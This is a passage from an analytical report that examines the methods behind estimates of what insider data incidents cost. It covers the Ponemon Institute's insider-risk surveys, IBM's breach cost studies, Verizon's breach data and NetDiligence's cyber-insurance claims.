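Only the first row gives a ratio from separate counts of both kinds of incident. That ratio is at the upper end of the range that Verizon's 2026 files suggest, two to six errors for each malicious breach. The agreement is weak evidence because both sources rely on breaches that somebody discovered, and a careful theft is likely to go undiscovered more often than a misdirected email.

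The Australian threshold leaves out thefts of company secrets, which could also push up the ratio of mistakes to thefts. In the American survey, about 170 businesses suspected an insider of stealing intellectual property, compared with about 128 for personal or financial data. If the 34 Australian cases were all thefts of personal data and the American proportions still applied, adding thefts of intellectual property would bring the malicious total to about 79 and lower the ratio to roughly 2.5 to 1. This estimate is rough because it leaves out mistakes that exposed company secrets, which nobody has counted. But the six-to-one ratio may not apply to a company that mainly worries about its designs.

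Health organizations, finance companies and Australian government agencies submitted 45% of the Australian notifications in the first half of 2025, but Eurostat's survey leaves out all three sectors. Its respondents are mostly manufacturers, builders, shops and other service companies. These may hold fewer sensitive records about individuals, so their mistakes and thefts could well differ from those of a hospital or a bank.

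Surveys also count affected organizations, while regulators count individual breaches. Suppose that 12 companies each send five emails to the wrong person and three other companies each have one employee who steals data. A survey would find 12 companies with mistakes and three with thefts, a ratio of 4 to 1, but there were 60 mistakes and three thefts, a ratio of 20 to 1. Careless disclosures probably recur within a company more often than deliberate ones. If they do, a ratio based on companies will understate how far mistakes outnumber malicious acts.

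Eurostat's survey does not give deliberate acts by employees a separate answer option, so its figures are consistent with mistakes being anywhere from about as common as deliberate acts to far more common. Adding that option would remove most of the uncertainty about the ratio.

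## How the annual cost of insider incidents is estimated

Organizations that had a serious insider incident spent an average of $19.5 million a year on such incidents, according to the Ponemon Institute's 2026 study. Outsiders with stolen credentials account for almost a quarter of that amount, and technology for about 30%. Excluding both, the average would be closer to $10.5 million.

The study is the seventh in a series that began in 2016. Its sponsor, DTEX, sells insider-risk software, so it benefits when the cost looks high. This is a reason to check who took part, what the researchers asked them and how the researchers calculated an annual cost from the answers, though the figure may still be right.

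### Who takes part

The Ponemon Institute studied 354 organizations in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific, and included only those that had at least one "material" insider incident. The $19.5 million figure is therefore the average annual cost among affected organizations, not the amount any organization should expect to lose in a year.

Including organizations that had no incidents can greatly lower the average cost. In PwC's *Insider Risk* (2026), a survey of the consultancy's clients, 33% reported an insider incident in the past 12 months. If a third of all organizations had incidents at the Ponemon Institute's average cost and the rest had none, the average over all organizations would be $6.5 million. In the UK government's survey, 6% of large businesses reported unauthorized access by staff. At that rate, the average would be $1.2 million. Both averages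 are only illustrations, because each survey defines incidents differently.

The researchers behind the Ponemon Institute's *2022 Cost of Insider Threats Global Report* (2022) warn that their participants aren't a random sample of affected organizations, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. They didn't test whether companies that declined to take part were different, and they believe their sample leans toward companies with more mature privacy or security programs. Such companies probably notice more incidents and have more staff and software to assign to each one, which would raise the average.

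The number of people interviewed rose about eightfold between the 2023 and 2026 editions without a similar rise in the number of organizations, which suggests that the researchers changed how they collect data. According to a DTEX press release, they interviewed 1,075 people at 309 organizations for the 2023 edition, or between three and four at each. For the 2026 edition they interviewed 8,750 people at 354 organizations, or about 25 at each. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* reports that the fieldwork took two months, which would mean about 200 interviews every working day. Perhaps most of these people filled in a questionnaire and only a few at each organization estimated costs.

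### From interviews to dollars

The institute uses activity-based costing, which estimates an incident's cost by adding up what the company spent on each activity in response. For example, the employer of the engineer who copied designs for a competitor might calculate the cost of its investigation by adding 200 hours of staff time at $80 an hour, a $40,000 bill from a forensic firm and $4,000 as a share of its monitoring software, for a total of $60,000. It would then do the same for the other activities.

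The 2022 report describes the method in detail and breaks down the average cost per incident:

| Activity | Negligent | Malicious | Credential theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and surveillance | $34,517 | $34,511 | $36,213 |
| Investigation | $121,511 | $126,545 | $136,111 |
| Escalation (alerting managers and organizing a first response) | $29,121 | $31,112 | $36,451 |
| Incident response | $112,345 | $119,711 | $129,118 |
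| Containment | $151,311 | $149,814 | $252,518 |
| Analysis afterward | $23,515 | $26,733 | $29,441 |
| Remediation (repairing systems and restoring data) | $12,611 | $159,636 | $185,145 |
| Total | $484,931 | $648,062 | $804,997 |

The institute's 2026 summary lists the same seven activities, so the method is probably much the same.

These amounts are interviewees' estimates, not figures from company accounts. For each activity, the interviewee marked a point on a printed line between a lower and an upper limit to show the direct cost. The researchers then asked for separate estimates of indirect costs, such as staff time, and of lost business. They preferred the line to an exact figure because it protected confidentiality and more people answered when it was used. The forms carried no company names or tracking codes, so nobody can check an answer against the company's invoices.

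The researchers also extrapolated the annual cost, multiplying the costs they collected for four consecutive weeks by 13. A company that estimated $1.5 million for its four weeks would have an annual cost of $19.5 million. Overestimating the four-week cost by $100,000 would add $1.3 million to the annual figure.

Scaling up is reasonable if the four weeks are typical, since quiet and busy periods should balance out over many companies. But a company that agrees to talk about insider incidents may well pick weeks in which it was dealing with one. The 2022 report doesn't say who chose the weeks. It also doesn't explain how the researchers matched four weeks of costs to a 12-month count of incidents, or how they accounted for incidents that took an average of 85 days to contain.

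Some of the amounts seem too high for ordinary mistakes. At $100 an hour, the reported cost of investigating an average negligent incident would pay for about 1,200 hours of work. A company would not spend that long investigating a salary list mailed to the wrong customer. Either the companies left out most of their small mistakes, or the estimates include much general security spending. The monitoring costs suggest the second explanation, because they are nearly identical for all three types of incident, as if one shared expense had been divided evenly among incidents.

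### Rebuilding the average

The 2026 headline is the number of incidents of each type multiplied by their average cost:

| Type of incident | Incidents per organization | Average cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent insider | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3 million |
| Malicious insider | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7 million |
| Credential theft | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5 million |
| All three | 25.4 | $765,768 | $19.5 million |
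| Without credential theft | 20.1 | $745,545 | $15.0 million |

The $15.0 million figure is more relevant to a company that wants to know what its own employees' mistakes and misconduct might cost. It may be slightly too low, because some employees carelessly give their passwords away.

The incident figures are inconsistent, however. The institute counted 7,490 incidents at 354 organizations, or about 21 each. An average of 25.4 would require almost 9,000.

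Different definitions are an unlikely explanation, because both figures in the 2022 report apparently cover the same organizations and the same kind of theft. The report lists 1,247 credential thefts at 278 organizations, or 4.5 each, but gives an average of 5.7. In the Ponemon Institute's *Cost of Insider Threats* (2020), the totals and averages agree for all three types of incident. The researchers may have since started averaging only over organizations that had at least one incident of a given type. An average of 5.7 could then be correct for organizations with credential thefts, but adding it to averages for different groups of organizations would be a mistake.

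If the total of 7,490 incidents is right, we can divide it using the institute's percentages (53% negligent, 27% malicious and 20% credential theft). The average annual cost then falls from $19.5 million to $16.2 million, or to $12.6 million without credential theft. If the averages are right and the total is wrong, the annual cost remains $19.5 million.

The cost per incident also varies between the institute's own studies. BetaNews' *Insider breaches hit 61 percent of enterprises* reports an average of $2.7 million for file-related breaches by insiders, from a Ponemon study for another security vendor. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average breach of any kind at $4.99 million. Breaches should cost more than incidents in general, so these figures don't contradict the $745,545 above, but the figures aren't interchangeable.

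### Small companies with very large costs

Organizations with fewer than 500 employees spent an average of $8.9 million a year on insider incidents, or more than $17,800 per employee. Those with more than 75,000 employees spent an average of $28.4 million, or less than $380 per employee.

Small companies can be expected to pay more per employee, because a security team or a monitoring system costs money even if it watches few people. The 2022 report says that the estimates include a share of fixed costs such as multiyear technology investments. But the estimated cost per employee differs by a factor of about 47. If a company with 499 employees had revenue of $200,000 per employee, insider incidents costing $8.9 million a year would take up 9% of its revenue.

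ObserveIT, which sponsored the first global edition of the study in 2018, reported an average cost of $1.8 million for organizations with fewer than 500 employees and $20 million for those with more than 75,000. In the 2020 edition, the average for small organizations was $7.68 million. Insider incidents are unlikely to have become four times as expensive for small companies in two years, so the later sample probably included a different kind of small company.

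The printed line could also be part of the explanation. If the interviewers offered small and large companies similar limits, small companies would give higher answers and large companies lower ones. The 2022 report says that interviewees could reset the limits, but not where the limits started or how many people moved them.

The published descriptions are unclear about which companies qualified. DTEX gives the range for 2026 as 500 to more than 75,000 employees, while the institute reports a cost for organizations with fewer than 500. The 2022 report contains the same contradiction. Its introduction starts the range at 500 employees, but 16% of the organizations in its sample had fewer.

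### Harm and spending on defense

The institute also breaks the total down by type of cost. In the 2026 study, technology made up 30%, or about $5.8 million a year. Disruption, mainly employees being unable to work normally, made up 19%, or about $3.7 million. The remaining 51% covers labor, cash outlays, changes to processes, lost revenue and overhead.

The technology category covers what companies spend on software and hardware to respond to insider incidents, including license fees and a yearly share of the purchase price. Some of this spending results from an incident, as when a company buys a forensic tool to investigate a theft. But a company that already had a monitoring license would have paid for it without an incident. Counting that license as a cost of incidents makes companies that buy more insider-risk software appear to lose more to insiders.

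Leaving out technology costs reduces the average from $19.5 million to $13.6 million. If technology makes up the same share of the cost of every type of incident, leaving out credential theft as well reduces it to about $10.5 million. This last figure is a better estimate of what insiders' actions cost the organizations in the study, although it still includes some overhead and may exclude some technology that companies bought because of an incident.

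Direct harm, meaning disruption and lost revenue, is an even smaller part of the total. In the 2022 edition, disruption made up 23% and lost revenue 7%. If lost revenue was still 7% in 2026, their combined share fell to 26%, or about $5.1 million. Most of the rest was spent on people and tools to deal with incidents.

The estimate probably misses some harm too. The researchers say they try to capture the theft of trade secrets and source code, but neither of their breakdowns has a separate line for the value of stolen information. If the engineer's designs help a competitor win customers five years later, four weeks of estimates from the security staff will include hardly any of that loss.

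### Savings credited to security tools

According to the 2026 study, average savings are $6.1 million from privileged access management, which controls accounts with special powers, such as those of administrators, and $5.1 million from user behavior analytics, which looks for unusual activity. On its download page for the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026), DTEX says that companies with an insider-risk program avoid seven incidents and save $8.2 million, and it calls the return on such programs "now proven".

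The study can't prove this, because companies decided for themselves whether to buy the tools. Those that did may also have had better-trained staff, clearer records or simpler systems, any of which could make incidents cheaper. But in the 2022 edition, 57% of respondents named past incidents, at their own company or at others, as the main reason for starting an insider-risk program. Some buyers may therefore have had unusually high costs to begin with, which would bias the comparison against the tools. To measure a tool's effect, researchers would have to compare similar companies before and after some of them adopted it, or randomly choose which companies got it first.

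The 2020 report shows that these savings are not reliable estimates of cause and effect. It credits ten tools and activities with average savings of $1.9 million to $3.4 million each, or $27.1 million in total. But the average company's annual cost was $11.45 million, and the highest in the sample was $26.99 million. If each saving were an independent effect, a company that adopted all ten would save more than any participant had spent. The savings must overlap heavily, and some may be due to other differences between companies.

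The relationship between speed and cost has a similar problem. Organizations that took more than 90 days to contain incidents had an average annual cost of $21.9 million, against $14.2 million for those that took less than 30 days. In *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks*, the institute's founder, Larry Ponemon (2026), sensibly advises companies to contain incidents as quickly as possible. But simple incidents are both quicker and cheaper to contain than complicated ones, so a company that speeds up its response is unlikely to save the whole $7.7 million difference.

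### The rise since 2018

The average annual cost has risen in every edition since 2018:

| Edition | Organizations | People interviewed | Incidents | Incidents per organization | Average annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 159 | 717 | 3,269 | 20.6 | $8.76 million |
| 2020 | 204 | 964 | 4,716 | 23.1 | $11.45 million |
| 2022 | 278 | 1,004 | 6,803 | 24.5 | $15.4 million |
| 2023 | 309 | 1,075 | 7,343 | 23.8 | $16.2 million |
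| 2025 | 349 | 8,306 | – | – | $17.4 million |
| 2026 | 354 | 8,750 | 7,490 | 21.2 | $19.5 million |

The first row comes from the Ponemon Institute's *The Real Cost of Insider Threats in 2018* (2018). The number of people interviewed for the 2025 edition comes from DTEX's *Ponemon Cybersecurity Report*.

The researchers recruited a new sample of companies for each edition, so the rise may partly reflect who took part. The mix of regions matters, for example, because North American organizations averaged $24 million in the 2026 edition and European ones $18.6 million. Results for single industries are even less stable. Health and pharmaceutical companies had a below-average cost of $11.86 million in 2022 but the highest of any industry, $28.8 million, in 2026. Only about 17 such companies took part in 2022, so a few unusual ones could have changed the average a lot.

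Based on the total counts in the table, incidents per organization fell from 24.5 to 21.2 between 2022 and 2026. The institute nevertheless says that insider incidents are becoming more frequent, citing the share of organizations with more than 20 incidents. That share was 68% in the 2026 edition, up from 57% in the previous one but close to the 67% in 2022.

Most of the increase in cost comes from negligence. The average cost of a negligent incident rose from $277,557 in the 2018 study, according to the 2022 report, to $747,107 in 2026. The average cost of a malicious incident rose much less, from $614,192 to $742,125. If negligent incidents still cost what they did in 2018, the headline annual cost for 2026 would be about $13 million.

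Inflation explains only part of this, since it should have raised the cost of malicious incidents as well. It is also unclear why a careless mistake now costs slightly more than a deliberate theft, when in 2018 it cost less than half as much. The companies may have become stricter about which mistakes they count, which would leave fewer cheap ones in the average. They may also have bought more security software and spread its cost over all their incidents, which would bring the average costs of different types of incidents closer together.

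The breakdown by activity doesn't settle the question. Between the 2020 and 2022 editions, the average cost of investigating a negligent incident more than doubled, from $49,441 to $121,511, while the cost of remediation fell from $67,036 to $12,611. Such large changes in opposite directions look more like a difference between samples, or an error, than a change in how companies handle these incidents.

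Some past results also changed between publications. The 2018 headline figure was originally $8.76 million, but the Ponemon Institute's *2025 Ponemon Insider Threat Report* (2025) gives it as $8.3 million. TechTarget, a technology publisher, reported in 2018 that a careless incident cost $283,281, which also differs slightly from the later figure. The 2020 edition originally gave the cost of a negligent incident as $307,111, which matches the total of the activities in its breakdown. The 2022 report gives $317,111 instead. This looks like a typing error, but it raised the 2020 headline figure from $11.45 million to $11.6 million, and the 2025 publication repeats the higher figure.

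### The case against loss surveys

Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley argued in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that survey-based estimates of cybercrime losses should not be trusted at all. They mainly examined consumer surveys about identity theft and phishing, and found that one or two people's unverified answers could account for most of a national estimate.

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people about their losses and use the answers to estimate the total for a population of 200 million. Each respondent then represents 200,000 people. If one respondent claims to have lost $50,000, that answer adds $10 billion to the estimate, even if it is exaggerated or invented.

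Large honest mistakes also push the average up, because a person who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but can overstate it by any amount. In a 2006 survey by the US Federal Trade Commission, researchers discarded the answers of two of the almost 5,000 respondents because they didn't describe real identity theft. Keeping both would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate of national losses, roughly tripling it.

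Rare and very uneven losses make the problem worse. If 2% of 1,000 respondents were victims, the estimate depends on only 20 people. If losses are as concentrated as wealth is in the United States, about half of the total will come from one of those 20.

Florêncio and Herley recommend comparing the mean with the median to see how concentrated the losses are. For US wealth, the mean is about four times the median. They consider the sample needed above that ratio too large to be practical. In complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, the mean loss was $5,580 and the median $575, a ratio of almost ten.

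### How far the criticism applies

The Ponemon study avoids some of these problems. It doesn't scale its results up to a national total, so an exaggerated answer affects only the sample average. Every participating organization had incidents to report, so the estimate doesn't depend on a few victims among hundreds of unaffected respondents.

In the 2020 edition, the mean annual cost was $11.45 million, close to the median of $10.80 million. Removing the most expensive company would have lowered the mean by less than 1%, so a single false answer or typing error could not account for it.

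But it is suspicious that the costs vary so little between companies. One reason may be that each company's total covers many incidents, so cheap and expensive ones average out. The printed line may also have discouraged extreme answers. A more serious possibility is that the sample was too small to include the rare, very expensive incidents that make up much of the true cost.

If one affected organization in 1,000 lost $2 billion to an insider each year, those losses would add $2 million to the true average. A random sample of 354 organizations would have about a 70% chance of including no such case, and its average would then miss that $2 million. If the sample included one, its average would rise by about $5.6 million. Missing such large losses could therefore bias the annual figure downward, even while other parts of the method bias it upward.

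Florêncio and Herley would discard any estimate published without a median or another measure of concentration. The institute's 2026 summary gives only averages, so it fails their test, although the 2020 report passed. Their objection to unverified answers applies to every edition, because the researchers never checked the estimates against accounting records. Interviewing more people wouldn't correct the error if most of them overestimate the cost of their own time or include software they would have bought anyway.

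Activity-based costing is a sensible method because asking about investigation, containment and repair separately should help people remember costs they would forget if asked for one total. For the 2020 edition, the researchers spoke to almost five people per company, including finance staff and security managers. These people know more about their own response costs than a consumer knows about what a thief gained. The institute publishes the method's limitations in its full reports.

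The study is therefore more useful for showing which activities cost the most than for estimating the cost of an incident. Containment was the most expensive activity in every edition from 2016 to 2022, and it ranks first again in the 2026 summary, at $247,587 per incident. A company can also use the seven activities as a checklist for calculating the cost of its own incidents, using timesheets and invoices instead of estimates marked on a line.

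## What a single insider breach costs

Data breaches by malicious insiders cost an average of $4.92 million, and those caused by insiders' mistakes cost an average of $3.62 million, according to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. The Ponemon Institute collected the data for that report, but in its own study of insider risks, the average was about $745,000 for either kind of incident. Cyber insurance claims from small and medium-sized companies average even less.

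### Which breaches enter the average

IBM sells security software, and it sponsors, analyzes and publishes the breach study. For the 2025 edition, the Ponemon Institute interviewed 3,470 people, including finance chiefs and security staff, at 600 organizations that had a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025.

The researchers behind IBM's average count an event as a breach if it potentially put confidential records at risk, while Verizon's analysts count only confirmed disclosures. If an employee left a customer database open on the internet and nobody could tell whether anyone had copied it, the case could enter IBM's average but not Verizon's count of breaches.

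The researchers also exclude very small and very large breaches. The breaches in the 2025 edition ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 records, where a record might be one customer's name and card number. The salary list that the clerk mailed to the wrong customer would be too small to include, because her company has only 2,000 employees. Most of the breaches that organizations report in Australia would also be too small, because they affect 100 people or fewer. If an administrator sold a database of a million customers, that breach would be too large.

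The $4.92 million is therefore an average for medium-sized breaches. Including small breaches would probably lower it and including the largest would raise it, but IBM doesn't publish the data needed to calculate the net effect.

IBM warns readers not to apply its cost per record to breaches of millions of records, and the figure also works badly for small numbers of valuable files, such as company secrets. The engineer who copied designs for a competitor may have taken only 50 files. Intellectual property was the most expensive type of data in the study, at $178 a record, but 50 files at that price come to $8,900, which is far too low if the designs took years to develop.

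### What the researchers add up

The study uses activity-based costing, like the insider study, but with different activities:

| Activity | What it includes | Average cost per breach |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | Investigation, audits, crisis management, briefing executives | $1.47 million |
| Lost business | Downtime, lost customers, damaged reputation | $1.38 million |
| Response after the breach | Help desks, credit monitoring, lawyers, discounts, fines | $1.20 million |
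| Notification | Informing regulators and the people affected | $0.39 million |
| Total | | $4.44 million |

Interviewees again marked their estimates on a line, and IBM acknowledges most of the same limitations that apply to the insider study.

IBM reports averages without medians, so readers can't tell whether a typical malicious insider breach costs close to the $4.92 million average or whether a few $20 million breaches pull that average up.

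### Deliberate and accidental breaches

The 2025 edition gives an average cost and duration for nine ways in which a breach can begin:

| How the breach began | Average cost | Days to identify | Days to contain | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious insider | $4.92 million | 194 | 66 | 260 |
| Supplier or supply chain compromise | $4.91 million | 196 | 71 | 267 |
| Phishing | $4.80 million | 192 | 62 | 254 |
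| Compromised credentials | $4.67 million | 186 | 60 | 246 |
| Denial-of-service attack | $4.41 million | 178 | 58 | 236 |
| Exploited vulnerability | $4.24 million | 180 | 65 | 245 |
| Physical theft or security issue | $4.07 million | 162 | 52 | 214 |
| Insider error | $3.62 million | 162 | 51 | 213 |
| System error | $3.61 million | 167 | 49 | 216 |

Breaches caused by insider mistakes cost almost exactly as much as those caused by system failures, and both cost less than any kind of attack. Breaches by malicious insiders cost about as much as those that began with a compromised supplier or a phishing email. The $1.30 million gap between malicious insiders and insider error may therefore reflect a general difference between attacks and accidents more than anything specific to insiders.

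Malicious insider breaches also took 47 days longer to identify and contain than breaches from insider error, with 32 of those extra days spent on identification. A dishonest employee has a reason to hide what they did, and their access looks normal because they have permission to open the files.

The 162 days taken to notice a mistake seems long, probably because the study's lower limit on size excludes most cases that are noticed quickly, such as a salary list sent to the wrong customer, who may well call the same afternoon. The mistakes that remain probably include many exposed databases, which can go unnoticed for months.

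The extra time doesn't fully explain the extra cost. In the 2025 edition, breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost an average of $5.01 million, and shorter ones cost $3.87 million. Even if every malicious insider breach had lasted more than 200 days and every breach from insider error had been shorter, the expected gap would be only $1.14 million, less than the $1.30 million in the study. Some breaches from insider error must have lasted more than 200 days, since they averaged 213. Unless costs also rise steeply with time within each duration group, something besides time must make malicious breaches more expensive.

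Even the $1.14 million difference between long and short breaches isn't purely an effect of time. The difference grew to $1.33 million in the 2026 edition, and SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) attributes it almost entirely to how fast organizations found and closed the security gap. But complicated breaches may be both slower to resolve and more expensive, as in the insider study.

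### A lead of $10,000

IBM reports that malicious insiders caused the most expensive breaches for the second year in a row. These breaches cost only $10,000 (0.2%) more than supply chain breaches, and one paragraph of IBM's 2025 report gives $4.91 million for both.

The first problem is the number of malicious insider cases. IBM's chart of nine breach causes has a horizontal axis that runs from 7% to 17% of breaches. Phishing was the most common cause at 16% and supply chain compromise was second at 15%, so malicious insiders should account for between 7% and 15%, or 42 to 90 of the 600 organizations. If the nine causes cover all breaches, the other seven average just under 10%, so about 60 malicious insider cases is a reasonable guess.

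With 60 cases, a single respondent who put the cost of a breach $600,000 higher would raise the average by $10,000, which could create or erase the lead.

The mix of countries in the sample matters even more. American organizations made up 11% of the sample, and their breaches cost an average of $10.22 million. Given the global average, this implies that breaches elsewhere cost about $3.7 million on average. If one more of the 60 malicious insider cases had been American, the average for malicious insiders would have risen by about $108,000, more than ten times the lead.

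A much larger study wouldn't easily settle the ranking either. If the cost of each kind of breach had a standard deviation of $2 million, researchers would need about 320,000 breaches of each kind for a $10,000 difference to be twice its standard error. The $2 million is a guess, because IBM doesn't publish the spread.

Malicious insiders probably belong near the top of the list, especially since they also came first the year before. But the data can't show whether they cost more than compromised suppliers or phishing.

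Chance is a less likely explanation for the $1.30 million cost gap between breaches by malicious insiders and breaches from insider error. With the same assumed spread and 60 cases of each, the standard error would be about $365,000, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. A different mix of countries could still explain it. If 31% of the malicious breaches but only 11% of those from error were American, that difference alone would produce roughly the whole gap. Such an imbalance seems unlikely, but a smaller one could easily account for part of the gap.

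### The 2026 edition

The average breach cost $4.99 million in the 2026 edition, up 12% from the year before. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the study covered 602 organizations and breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records. The same article wrongly gives the overall average as $6 million. A press release from IBM (2026) shows that this figure is the average for malicious breaches in which attackers used AI.

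Breaches that began with voice or text-message phishing cost the most, at $5.29 million, according to Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. Enzoic's *The Rising Cost of Trusted Access* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells credential monitoring, gives figures of $5.23 million for other social engineering, such as impersonating the help desk, and $5.07 million for the abuse of valid accounts. The $60,000 difference between voice and text phishing and other social engineering is too small to support ranking one above the other.

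IBM's summary page for 2026 and the detailed press coverage don't list separate costs for malicious insiders or insider error. IBM may have stopped treating malicious insiders as a separate cause. Its categories seem to have changed, since IBM's *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026) lists "drive-by compromise", in which visiting a website infects a computer, which was not a category in the 2025 chart.

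Voice and text phishing was the most expensive category, averaging $5.29 million per breach. If malicious insiders are still a separate category, their average can't be higher than that. The cost of a malicious insider breach would then have risen by at most 7.5%, compared with 12% for breaches in general, and malicious insiders would no longer be the most expensive category.

The removable media category may now include some insider breaches. Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026) reports that just under 10% of breaches involved a person physically carrying data away on removable media, such as a USB drive. Security Management reports that these breaches took 258 days to identify and contain, almost the same as the 260 days for malicious insider breaches in 2025. An employee is the obvious suspect, but a visitor or an outsider with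 a stolen badge could also take data this way.

Human error was the root cause of 23% of breaches in IBM's 2026 edition, down from 26% in 2025. This category differs from insider error, so multiplying its share by the cost of insider error would be a mistake. In 2025, insider error must have started less than 15% of breaches, since supply chain compromise was the second most common starting point at 15%. At least 11 of the 26 percentage points for human error must therefore come from breaches that IBM lists under other starting points. These may include breaches in which an employee fell for a phishing email.

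### Why the insider study shows almost no gap

In the 2025 breach study, breaches by malicious insiders cost 36% more than breaches caused by insider error. But in the Ponemon Institute's 2026 insider study, malicious and negligent incidents cost almost the same.

Companies in the insider study may have spread the cost of security software over all their incidents, but adding the same amount to each incident can't by itself make their costs equal. Suppose a mistake costs $300,000 and a theft $600,000, and a company adds $230,000 of software to each. The theft now costs 57% more than the mistake instead of twice as much, but the difference is still $300,000. The totals could be equal only if the companies also reported nearly equal costs for everything else.

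A better explanation may be that interviewees in the insider study couldn't separate the incidents. Their organizations averaged more than 20 insider incidents a year, and a security manager who spent a month on one theft and several mistakes may well divide the hours evenly when a researcher asks about each type. Interviewees in the breach study probably didn't have to divide their hours, because each organization seems to have contributed only one breach. IBM gives the same total, 6,485, for the breaches and the organizations it has studied since 2005.

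Companies may also report only their worst mistakes but every malicious act they discover, however small, because each act leads to a disciplinary case. This selection would raise the average cost of negligence in the insider study. The breach study applies the same size limits to every cause, so its mistakes and thefts are closer in size.

Lost customers also count for more in the breach study. Lost business made up 31% of the average cost in 2025, while lost revenue made up 7% of costs in the 2022 insider study. If customers forgive an accident more readily than a theft, the difference would show up in the breach study's costs but mostly not in the insider study's. IBM doesn't break down lost business by cause, so nobody outside the project can test this.

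In the insider study's 2022 data, malicious incidents did cost 34% more than negligent ones. The similarity to the breach study's 36% is probably a coincidence, because about 90% of the 2022 gap came from repairing systems and restoring data, and the breach study has no cost category for that work.

The breach study is the better source for comparing breaches of similar size, and it suggests that breaches by malicious insiders cost more than those caused by insider error. The size of the difference is uncertain because there are few cases and the mix of countries is unknown.

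### What insurers record

Insurance claims avoid one weakness of both studies because insurers have a reason to ask for invoices. NetDiligence, a US company that makes risk management software for the cyber insurance industry, collects claims from insurers each year. Its 2025 study covers 10,402 claims for incidents between 2020 and 2024, and 9,171 of those claims had costs of at least $1,000, according to a NetDiligence press release (2025).

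Few of these claims involve insiders. In the slides for NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report*, ransomware accounts for 26% of claims and business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a work email account, for 19%. Staff mistakes account for about 1%, or roughly 100 claims in five years. Rogue employees are not listed separately, so they should account for less than 1%. Another 23% of claims fall under "other", unknown and minor causes, and some of those may involve insiders too.

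Mistakes are far more common in other sources. They caused about 8% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 files and 29% of those that Australian organizations reported in late 2025. Even if we count every non-criminal claim as a mistake, mistakes make up at most 3% of NetDiligence's claims in any year. Many mistakes probably cost less than the company's insurance deductible, the amount it must pay before the insurer pays anything, so the company has no reason to claim. The mistakes that do lead to a claim are therefore likely to be unusually expensive.

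The slides don't give a separate cost for staff mistakes or rogue employees. MLT Aikins, a Canadian law firm, reports that criminal incidents in the same study cost much more on average than non-criminal ones. This fits the difference between attacks and accidents in the breach study, but it is weak evidence about rogue employees, because the criminal incidents include all the ransomware cases, which outnumber cases involving rogue employees by at least 25 to 1.

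For claims of all kinds, company size makes an enormous difference:

| Claims with crisis service costs | Average total cost, 2020–2024 | Average total cost, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with revenue under $2 billion | $325,000 | $230,000 |
| Companies with revenue of $2 billion or more | $11.9 million | $4.9 million |

Crisis services are outside help such as forensic investigators and lawyers. The average for large companies is based on only 115 claims over five years, so a few claims can change it a lot. NetDiligence reports that large companies made 2% of all claims but accounted for more than half of the costs.

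The slides don't include medians, but only 56 claims from large companies reached $5 million. Even if all 56 were among the 115 with crisis service costs, the median for those 115 was below $5 million, while the mean was $11.9 million.

A few very large losses account for much of this difference. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study 2024 Report* (2024), which also covered just over 10,000 claims, reported claims ranging from less than $1,000 to more than $500 million. A single $500 million claim adds about $50,000 to the average of 10,000 claims but has almost no effect on the median. The breach study's upper size limit tends to exclude such losses.

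The averages also change a lot between editions. Carrier Management (2025), a trade publication for insurance executives, reports that costs rose by almost 30% for small and medium-sized companies between the 2024 and 2025 editions and fell by 19% for large ones. It also matters whether a figure covers the whole cost of an incident or only what the insurer paid. MLT Aikins notes that payouts covered 32% of incident costs.

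### Costs across the sources

| Source | Incidents covered | Negligent (mean) | Malicious (mean) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon Institute, 2026 | Insider incidents at organizations with at least one material incident | $747,107 | $742,125 | Not given |
| IBM, 2025 | Breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records | $3.62 million | $4.92 million | Not given |
| NetDiligence, smaller companies, 2020–2024 | Claims with crisis service costs | $325,000 for all causes | Not separate | Not given |
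| NetDiligence, large companies, 2020–2024 | Claims with crisis service costs | $11.9 million for all causes | Not separate | Below $5 million |

The average costs in IBM's breach study would be unusually high for most insured companies. Among companies with revenue under $2 billion, only 66 of 8,936 claims (0.7%) reached $5 million, so a malicious insider breach at the study's average cost would rank among roughly the most expensive 1%. Among large companies, 24% of claims reached $5 million.

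The gap exists partly because the two datasets cover different companies. The smaller companies in the claims study had average revenue of $108 million, and many of their incidents would be too small for the breach study. The breach study also includes a company's own staff time and an estimate of the customers it will lose, both of which may be missing from a claims file.

Cost estimates for compromised insiders vary by a similar amount. The Ponemon Institute's insider study puts the average cost of credential theft at $842,462. In the claims data, business email compromise, phishing and bank fraud cost small and medium-sized companies an average of $106,000, about one-eighth as much. These frauds don't always involve a stolen password, so the two categories only partly overlap.

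Carrier Management (2026) cites the Ponemon Institute's $19.5 million, an organization's annual cost for all its insider incidents, alongside IBM's $4.92 million, the cost of one malicious breach. The Ponemon study counted more than 20 insider incidents a year at the average affected organization, most of them far too small or too cheap to resemble the breaches in IBM's study. Dividing the first figure by the second would therefore understate the number of incidents, at about four a year.

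## Which insiders cause the harm, and with what access

Most insiders who cause data breaches are end users. In Verizon's 2026 data, they make up 75% of the insiders with a known job role, and system administrators make up 19%. An individual administrator is probably a greater risk than an individual end user, because companies employ so few administrators. But people without administrator rights caused some of the most expensive insider incidents of recent years.

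### Job roles in mistakes and misuse

Verizon's analysts know the insider's job role in 1,000 of the roughly 2,700 insider breaches. The known roles include end users, who are staff who use an organization's systems but don't run them. Developers account for 4.1%, according to *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary of Verizon's report by the security company Positive Technologies.

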